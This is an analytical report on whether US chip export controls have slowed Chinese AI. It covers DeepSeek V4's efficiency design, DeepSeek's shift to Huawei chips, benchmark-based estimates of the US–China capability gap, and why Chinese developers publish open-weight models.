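Export controls did not create the bottleneck in this example, so the example does not measure how far they have set DeepSeek back. The 50 GB/s is the speed of the network card between machines, not of the link that Nvidia cut, and many H100 clusters use cards of the same speed. The 900 GB/s figure is for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips with fast links. American rules bar Chinese companies from buying that system, which prevents them from using it to relieve the bottleneck.

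### What DeepSeek changed in V4

DeepSeek previewed its V4 models, Pro and Flash, in April 2026. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can process texts of up to one million tokens.

At that length, attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to earlier ones, becomes the main demand on computing resources. Ordinary attention covers every earlier token. V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer that need less computation. One kind compresses the stored context to a quarter of its length, then selects the most relevant entries. With a million tokens, V4-Pro selects 1,024 of about 250,000 entries. The other kind compresses the context to 1/128 of its length and uses all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. The last 128 tokens also stay available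 uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most.

DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for stored context. V3.2 was already efficient. The memory saving would be useful on a Huawei chip, an H20 or the newest Nvidia hardware, so it is not evidence that a particular chip or rule shaped the design.

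V4 also stores its experts' weights as 4-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of 8-bit weights but don't raise the peak speed of calculation on existing chips. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could run these operations about a third more efficiently.

In the new model, DeepSeek dropped V3's rule that a token can reach at most four machines and instead redesigned how chips divide the work. The rule therefore looks like a temporary adjustment rather than a lasting feature of Chinese models.

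DeepSeek replaced its earlier method with one that overlaps communication and calculation more finely. The system divides the experts into small groups, which DeepSeek calls waves. The chips start calculating as soon as the data for one wave arrives, while data for the next wave is still travelling and results from the previous one are being sent back. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version, and tasks where quick responses matter most up to 1.96 times as fast.

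The communication stays hidden only if it takes no longer than the calculation. DeepSeek expresses this as a condition on the chip's peak computing speed, C, and its link speed, B. Suppose that a token is a list of h numbers and that an expert has an inner width of d. The expert multiplies the token by three matrices of size h × d. Each entry in a matrix requires a multiplication and an addition, so the expert performs 6hd operations. The token takes h bytes on the way there and 2h bytes on the way back, or 3h in total. The condition is therefore:

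C/B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

In V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations for every byte the link can carry. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second (2,000 TFLOP/s) would need:

B ≥ 2,000 × 10¹² / 6,144 ≈ 326 GB/s

This is a useful test of the American rule because the H800 and H100 both reach about 1,979 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. The H100's unrestricted link meets the condition at 450 GB/s in each direction, while the H800's falls short at 200 GB/s. The gap is smaller in practice, since chips rarely run at peak speed and slower calculation leaves more time for communication. Traffic leaving the machine travels at 50 GB/s, well below what the condition requires on either chip.

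DeepSeek concludes that chip makers should aim for this balance, because bandwidth beyond it brings little benefit. A company that expects to use chips with modest links has a reason to want such a design. But fast links are expensive everywhere, and *DeepSeek-V4* does not give export controls as the reason.

### How far DeepSeek has moved to Huawei chips

Nobody outside the companies knows how the training of DeepSeek's V4 was divided between Huawei and Nvidia chips, according to Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026). The Standard (2026) also reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used. Even so, a common claim is that V4 was trained entirely on Chinese chips, and the Quartz article's own headline described the model as "built on Chinese chips".

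Huawei itself claimed less. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. "Part" could mean most of the work or a short final stage. Huawei also had a commercial reason to make the claim, and DeepSeek has not published details that confirm or contradict it.

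The technical evidence in *DeepSeek-V4* is mixed. DeepSeek tested its expert scheduling on Huawei's Ascend chips, which shows that it took the hardware seriously, but it initially released only the Nvidia version of that code. Its engineers also compared their new code with versions they had written by hand in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, sometimes bit for bit. This suggests that Nvidia chips remained the standard in daily work, though it does not prove that DeepSeek trained the model on them.

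Whether DeepSeek could train its models on Huawei chips depends largely on the stage of training. Pre-training builds a model from large amounts of text and takes most of the compute, while post-training refines that model to follow instructions or perform particular tasks. The failed attempt on Huawei's Ascend chips that the Financial Times reported in August 2025 is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek could move a large pre-training run to them within a few months, but it does not rule out a smaller role for the chips, such as in post-training.

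Other researchers have since shown that Ascend chips can handle V4's post-training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, described a project by Huawei and several Shenzhen institutions that updated all of V4-Pro's parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. A month later, one of those institutions, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, published the technical details of such work in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The chips reached only 11.67 per cent of their theoretical speed with publicly available software, but 34.22 per cent after the team reorganised the work and rewrote much of the low-level code.

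The team's measurements also show how well V4's design suits Huawei's chip. Communication took up 52.2 per cent of the measured time, but the exchange of tokens among experts took only 7.6 per cent, thanks to the fast links in Huawei's large systems. Selective attention was a much bigger problem, taking about a quarter of the time not spent on communication, more than the matrix multiplications that normally dominate. The model has to collect scattered entries from memory, and the chip's calculating units sit mostly idle meanwhile.

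A company designing a model mainly for the 910C would probably not have chosen this kind of attention, at least without better code for it. But DeepSeek may have had newer chips in mind, since Huawei announced on the day of the preview that V4 ran on its Ascend 950 systems. DeepSeek has also explicitly linked one design choice to Chinese hardware, saying in August 2025 that it had chosen an 8-bit number format in V3.1 for Chinese chips that were due to appear soon.

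DeepSeek has greatly expanded its support for Huawei's chips since April. On 30 September it released versions of its core software for Huawei's Ascend chips, including its libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication among experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that the two companies need each other because DeepSeek cannot buy enough compute and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove that its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or possibly 2027. In early December DeepSeek published the inference code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

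These releases mostly concern the software that connects a model to a chip, which engineers can rewrite without changing the model's architecture. So far the move to Huawei seems to have changed DeepSeek's code more than its models.

DeepSeek's V5 may be a larger test. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) traces the plan to a 3 November report in the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the planned core hardware for training. If DeepSeek carries out this reported plan, its engineers will have to account for the 950's strengths and weaknesses from the start.

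### Would Chinese developers have chosen these designs anyway?

Google researchers were training mixture-of-experts language models years before the first chip controls. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, combine the same design with expert weights of about four bits. DeepSeek credits OpenAI for a technique it used to keep V4's training stable. OpenAI had far better access to chips than DeepSeek, so none of these choices requires a shortage caused by export controls.

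Chip limits did not lead every Chinese company subject to them to adopt an efficient design. Alibaba released the dense Qwen2.5 72B in September 2024, almost two years after the controls began. It needs more calculation per token than DeepSeek's much larger V3, and more than four times as much memory for stored context. Alibaba may have felt less pressure to use chips efficiently because it has its own cloud business, or it may have preferred a design that was easier to train.

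Chinese designs have since become more alike. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both use linear attention instead of ordinary attention in about three-quarters of their layers. A linear attention layer updates a fixed-size summary with every token instead of keeping a store that grows with the text. This serves the same purpose as V4's compressed attention but works differently. Tighter chip supplies could explain the trend, but so could growing demand for models that work through long documents, or Chinese developers' habit of publishing methods that their rivals can copy.

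Developers who are short of compute have good reason to make very sparse models, which use only a small share of their experts at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or 1.8 per cent, according to the company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). The share was 3.1 per cent in DeepSeek-V3 and is 1.6 per cent in V4-Pro.

Accounts differ on how short of compute Moonshot was. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on K3's pre-training, says the company has not disclosed the type or number of chips it used. The article guesses that Moonshot had several thousand chips of the H100's generation or their equivalent, but no large installation of GB200s. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with the newer GB300 and used others in Thailand,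 "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. If Kratsios is right, a lack of advanced chips can't fully explain K3's economical design.

Moonshot's software is a better indication of which hardware it had in mind. Lü (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态*, reports that Moonshot published attention code that runs 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as a standard version on Nvidia's H20, a chip that American rules left available. But the underlying attention method is useful on other chips too.

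Linear attention does not suit every Chinese chip. Zhang and colleagues ran a small Qwen3.5 model on Huawei's Ascend 310P, a chip for local devices rather than data centres. At 4,096 tokens, a linear attention layer needed 8.7 times fewer multiplications than an ordinary one but took about three times as long, because the standard code kept moving data in and out of memory. Developers had written that code for graphics chips like Nvidia's, which can do other work while they wait for data. After Zhang and colleagues reorganised the calculation for Huawei's chip, without changing the model, the linear attention step ran up to 36 times as fast.

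## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though nobody can say by how much. Most estimates put the best Chinese models of 2026 three to eight months behind the best American ones, and the gap in test scores grew in the autumn. The evidence that chip shortages hurt Chinese developers is stronger for serving large numbers of users than for training a top model.

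### How test scores become months

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines 37 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It measures a Chinese model's lag as the time since an American model first scored as high. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score in mid-April.

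These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the uncertainty range for V3.2, from 141.0 to 147.2 points, spans more than five months of progress.

CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance of success is:

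p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which put it eight months behind. V4-Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

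DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap was smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model trails the frontier by about three to six months, but it bases this on reasoning tests and reports that V4 also trails Google's best model in knowledge.

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) went further and concluded that the distance between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) put the remaining gap at 2.7 per cent, based on scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The percentage is hard to interpret because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Top models score about 1,500, so a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Many of the voters' questions are too easy to show a difference between two strong models.

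### Why private tests show a larger gap

CAISI's results for V4-Pro depend heavily on the test.

| Test | Questions | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 79% |
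| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | Private | 44% | 78% |

Developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or by accident when its questions leak into their data. That would explain why V4-Pro falls behind on PortBench, but not the equally large gap on the hacking puzzles, which are public. Difficulty must explain part of the pattern, since two models that both score nearly 100 per cent in mathematics have little room to differ.

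CAISI is part of the government that imposes the chip controls, and its parent agency, NIST, says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reported smaller gaps when it found them. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, released in June, about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result for hacking. According to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), the institute found recent open-weight Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

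### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 briefly seemed to settle whether the chip controls had slowed Chinese AI. When it launched on 16 July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points and ranked it third, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A month earlier, the best open-weight models had scored 44. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

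scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Opus 4.8 was only 49 days older than K3, and warned readers not to take the scores at face value. The commentator thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and probably six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

Government testers then found that Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the strongest American models at cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, and it completed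 the network attack in one of its ten attempts.

Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader. Three days later Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, which gives 60 per cent of its weight to tests whose questions or answers are not public. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind the leader. The gap was widest in scientific work on a computer, where K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and the leader 63, and on a very hard exam of knowledge and reasoning, where they scored 37 and 68. But K3.1 Pro beat every other model on one coding test.

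New tests cannot explain the gap's later growth. By early December it had reached 18 points on the same index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47.

Alibaba had meanwhile launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that the model came near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro. The claim is the company's own and covers only coding. MiniMax-M4 was the top Chinese model on the broader index, so Qwen4-Max had either scored no higher there or not yet been ranked.

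The gap in points can widen even when the gap in time is modest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones, and found K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken seven months. The leading models now seem to improve faster, so each month of delay adds more points to the gap.

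| Estimate by | Chinese model | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model at each date since 2023 | 37 benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Public and private tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Public and private tests | 6 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Overall judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
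| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Time to match earlier scores | 3 months |

### What release dates and prices hide

These estimates date a model from its release, but a developer may have finished it months earlier. Comparisons of public models also leave out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected organisations. In CAISI's July results, that model beat GPT-5.5 in both software tests and in developing exploits. If American companies hold back their best models longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than the published one.

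Government action can also change the measured gap. In mid-June, after the US order against Anthropic, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points but listed it as unavailable. The best available American model was Opus 4.8, with 56. The American lead over the best open-weight models therefore fell from 16 points to 12 without any Chinese progress.

Scores also depend on how much compute a model spends on each question. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, at ten times the cost. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max gained 10 points over its predecessor, but on one set of office tasks it needed 64 steps per task instead of 14, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. A developer with scarce chips can make up for a weaker model by spending more compute on each answer, but this uses more of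 those chips.

Some Chinese models are still cheap, but others cost as much as or more than American models that score higher. V4-Pro cost less than a comparable small OpenAI model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. Huxiu reported that by December Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task for a score of 42, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 for $1.01. These figures reflect the prices developers charge as well as their costs, and a company short of chips has little reason to attract more users with low prices.

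### Evidence that the controls work

Chinese developers name chips as their main limit. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

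Executives may blame chips for other failings, but DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 is harder to dismiss because it links the shortage to a specific weakness. In it, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to using less compute in training. A compute shortage should limit a model's knowledge, because models learn facts through training and reasoning cannot replace them.

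Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of launching K3, which suggests that it lacked the computing capacity to serve more users. Any developer can underestimate demand, and American companies also limit heavy users. But an American developer with enough money can add capacity by buying or renting the best chips on the market, which Moonshot could not lawfully buy.

The American lead in total compute may also matter more each year. Companies use spare compute to test ideas and, increasingly, to run AI agents that do research. Huxiu reported that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude had risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. If such agents speed up progress, a company with more chips can improve its next model faster, and the gap should grow even if Chinese researchers are equally skilled.

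The growing gap of autumn 2026 fits this argument, but it has another possible cause. 佘 (2026) noted in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese companies had released only smaller, faster models between late July and K3.1 Pro. Over the same months, American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. Less access to American models' answers could have slowed Chinese developers without any change in their chip supply.

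### Evidence that they fail or backfire

Chinese models are less far behind than the gap in computing power would suggest. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had five times China's computing performance in their dataset, and that the performance of leading AI clusters doubled every nine months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 21 months, roughly three times Epoch AI's average capability gap. This comparison is rough because the fivefold figure describes whole countries, while the doubling time describes single clusters.

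The link is even weaker for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and Moonshot about 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute and scored 2.4 points higher, a gap equal to about two months of progress. Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference in compute. Amazon faces no chip ban, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro.

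Supporters of the controls can reasonably reply that reaching a level of ability for the first time takes many failed experiments, which a follower can skip by reading published research or training on the leader's outputs. A small gap between US and Chinese models may exist because following is easier than leading, so it does not show that Chinese companies could lead without more chips.

DeepSeek's work on software for Huawei's Ascend chips supports the critics' other argument, that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Each developer that moves its code to Huawei's chips makes it easier for others to follow, and American suppliers may not win those customers back if the controls end. However, Beijing has also been pushing companies towards domestic chips with its own restrictions, so American policy is not the only cause of the shift.

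A study of thirty semiconductor firms supports a narrower version of this argument. It found higher research spending among firms affected by the controls, which suggests that they did not respond by giving up. But higher spending does not always lead to better products. A company cut off from foreign tools may have to pay to reinvent what it used to buy, so its spending rises while its products get worse. Subsidies could also raise spending, since the firms most exposed to American controls are likely to be the ones Beijing most wants to support. Thirty firms is a small sample for separating these causes. The study also covers only companies that make chips, so it cannot show whether AI developers gained or lost. Evidence that the controls backfired would have to come from the number and quality of the chips that Chinese factories deliver.

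### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the chip controls. The period before the first controls, in October 2022, is a poor baseline because ChatGPT did not yet exist and few of today's benchmarks did. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, so it covers only the period after the first controls. The average gap of seven months could be twice what it would have been without the controls, or about the same.

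Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in the Stanford report's latest count, according to Caixin Global, far more than in any other country. Because of this difference in funding, Chinese developers would probably have had less compute than their American rivals even with free access to Nvidia's products, so the chip controls probably don't explain the whole gap.

Chinese developers have not been under strict controls for long, either. Until November 2026 they could still rent advanced chips abroad, and a company with a large stock of earlier purchases can keep training competitive models long after a ban. The capability gap up to 2026 is therefore evidence about leaky controls. A small gap could mean either that controls do not work or that Washington has barely tried them.

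Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable too, because other things change over the same period. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared almost four years after the first rule and did better against its rivals than earlier Chinese models had, but improved training methods, more investment, rented chips and distillation could each have contributed. The US government also alleges that Moonshot used banned Nvidia servers. If it did, K3 is stronger evidence of how well the rules were enforced than of what a company can do without advanced chips.

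### Training a top model and serving it

Considering training and serving separately resolves much of the disagreement. Training a model ends after weeks or months, but serving it takes more chips as the number of users grows.

Serving a popular model can quickly take more computation than training it. Training on one token takes about six operations for each parameter in use, while reading or writing a token for a customer takes about two. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about as much computation as serving 99 trillion. ByteDance said in December 2025 that its Doubao models were handling more than 50 trillion tokens a day. Serving that many with V4-Pro would take as much computation in two days as the model's main training run. This rough estimate leaves out failed experiments and later training, and ByteDance can serve many requests with smaller models or by reusing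 earlier work. Even so, a company could have enough chips to train an excellent model but far too few to serve everyone who wants to use it.

This happened to Moonshot, and it may help explain the price of K3. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4 for its previous model. K3 is also much larger and costs more to run, so the increase does not prove that the company was rationing access.

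A shortage of chips for serving customers can still weaken later models. Customers bring in revenue for the next training run, but the chips used to serve them can't also be used for research, which was Lin's complaint. Chip controls could therefore leave China with a few very good models but slow their spread through its economy, and benchmarks would not measure most of that effect.

### What each side expects in 2027

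In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. Well-enforced controls would then determine whether China had such systems too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they fall behind. If Amodei is right, the remote-access rule should delay Chinese flagship models in 2027, widen the gap with US models on difficult tests and make Chinese developers ration use more, because domestic factories cannot replace the chips they used to rent in time.

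If opponents of the controls, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, are right, Huawei should sell every chip it can make, more developers should follow DeepSeek in adapting their software to those chips, and Chinese models should stay within months of American ones. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend 950s in 2027, which would be a good test. A strong model, released on time and trained mainly on those chips, would be better evidence that Chinese chips can replace American ones than any company's research budget. A long delay would support the case for controls, though a difficult new model design could also cause a delay.

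Any effect on training may be hard to see in the first half of the year. Existing overseas data centres can serve large Chinese customers without a licence until mid-February, and models released in the spring will mostly have been trained on chips available before then. Companies that rent computing power abroad to serve users should be affected sooner, through higher prices, slower answers or closed subscriptions.

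## Why do Chinese developers publish their models, and could Beijing stop them?

Judging by their own accounts, Chinese developers seem to publish their models mainly to win users and foreign customers. Scarce compute probably adds to the appeal, but it can't be the whole reason, because some companies under the same chip controls keep their best models closed. Beijing could stop future releases. Since 16 October 2026, developers have had to register before they export certain AI technology. A draft rule would also require licences for the most capable models, although the Ministry of Commerce has promised near-automatic approval for publishing them.

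Few developers who publish a model's weights also share their training data and code, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out.

### What developers gain from publishing

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy there, said in a 2025 interview that R1's success had shown the company it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its online service. He compared this to making a cake bigger before taking a bite. Cheung and Wang (2026) quote the interview in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

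Li's other reason was trust. He said Americans "just don't accept your API" when the company behind it is Chinese. An API lets a customer's software use a model over the internet, so the developer receives the customer's data and can cut off the service. A customer who downloads the weights avoids both problems, but any slant from training remains in the model.

Foreign customers matter to Chinese developers because domestic ones pay so little. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard that text services and general assistants earned developers little at home, and that a growing share of their revenue came from abroad (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Publishing weights for free has brought these developers attention in foreign markets. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that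 developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen.

The drawback of publishing a model is that anyone with enough chips can host it and sell access, possibly for less than its developer charges. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. It already reaches huge numbers of people through its own apps, so it presumably needs the publicity from publishing less. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family, but it kept Qwen 3 Max closed and did the same with Qwen4-Max in November 2026. In January of that year, Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in which engineers wanted to publish everything and managers cared more about API revenue.

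### How far chips and state policy explain it

Cheung and Wang emphasize compute more. They argue that China cannot match American hardware, so its developers publish their models and let programmers around the world improve them. In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion. Publishing may also ease a shortage of chips for inference, since customers who download a model run it on their own hardware.

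There is some evidence that outsiders improve published models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a public leaderboard to compare 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that others had adapted from such releases. The best of the adapted models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, most clearly among small models. Part of that advantage is probably luck, because the best of many attempts tends to beat a single official score. Developers can also train an adapted model specifically for the leaderboard's tests.

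But a chip shortage is also a reason to keep a model closed, since a company that needs money for hardware may do better by charging everyone who uses its best models. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek all face American chip controls but have made different choices about publishing their models, so a company's business seems to matter at least as much as its chip supply.

Cheung and Wang also argue that open weights help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware and software to a model without the developer's involvement. The benefit is real, but it is a weaker motive for publishing because a developer could get much of it by sharing a closed model privately with Huawei. DeepSeek and Huawei already work closely together.

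The Chinese government was encouraging open-source software before Washington restricted AI chips. Its five-year plan of 2021 promoted open-source communities, and a 2025 policy called for a thriving open-source ecosystem in AI. Officials also have security reasons to like open weights, because ministries, banks and the armed forces can run such a model offline, adapt it with classified data and keep using it even if the developer withdraws its service. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, sees a diplomatic benefit too, since countries that adopt Chinese models may also accept the technical standards that come with them.

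All of this explains why officials approve of publishing, but it doesn't show that they told anyone to publish. Li attributed Z.ai's change of course to DeepSeek's success, and the lab leaders who met with Graylin and colleagues described Alibaba's closed models as a business decision.

### Did American policy push programmers towards open models?

Jin and colleagues looked for a response to American policy in records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, copies of a project that programmers make in their own accounts to use or change. They compared activity in the five weeks before and after four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

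Around these events, forks, or copies, of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series that Jin and colleagues associate with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks. The American series rose by 0.012, or one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted compute. Jin and colleagues also compared the two countries' activity on other kinds of software to check whether Chinese programmers had been busier in general.

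The measure of nationality is very rough, however. Jin and colleagues assigned each fork to a country by the hour at which it happened, counting hours 0 to 17 as Chinese and hours 18 to 23 as American, so the "Chinese" series covers three-quarters of the day. If the hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records normally are, the series includes the whole working day in India, most of it in Europe and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in interest would then raise the Chinese series more than the American one, by a factor of three if forks were spread evenly over the day. The reported Chinese rise is about 12 times the American one, so the difference in length between the two periods is unlikely to explain all of it, but programmers outside China could still account for a good part.

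DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, 24 days after the last event, and a major release could lead to a burst of copying even without US action. The first two events were less than nine weeks apart, so their five-week windows overlap, and both came before ChatGPT made language models popular.

Even a perfect measure of forks would not explain why companies publish their models. Forks are programmers' copies of code, some of it American, whereas a model's developer decides whether to release its weights. Jin and colleagues say only that their results are "consistent with" a response to American policy.

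Their second finding is that Chinese research moved towards efficiency after the controls of October 2022. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for topics such as compression, memory use and running models on small devices. For each topic and quarter they calculated:

(Chinese count − US count) − (Chinese count − US count in the third quarter of 2022)

The result rose in several of these areas. But the formula uses raw counts, so the result also rises when both countries publish more. If China starts with 100 papers on a topic and the United States with 80, and both double their output, the difference grows from 20 to 40 although neither country has changed its priorities. China's total output of AI research grew quickly in these years. The sample also starts in 2022, which leaves only three quarters of data to show whether the trend began before the controls.

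Jin and colleagues then asked where Chinese models are used. American and Chinese researchers mentioned them in papers at broadly similar rates, and researchers at American companies mentioned them too. US patents, however, often named Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models in legal documents. If so, patents understate how much American businesses use them.

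Timing could also explain much of this pattern. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so most applications filed after R1's release were not public until the second half of 2026. ChatGPT and the first Llama came out about two years before R1, so they have had much longer to appear in patents.

### From private talks to a draft rule

Because publishing a model can't be undone, some Chinese legal scholars want the government to decide in advance what developers may release. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers could publish basic technology after filing it with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology at the core of national security would normally stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, called for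 a ban on publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, according to Cheung and Wang.

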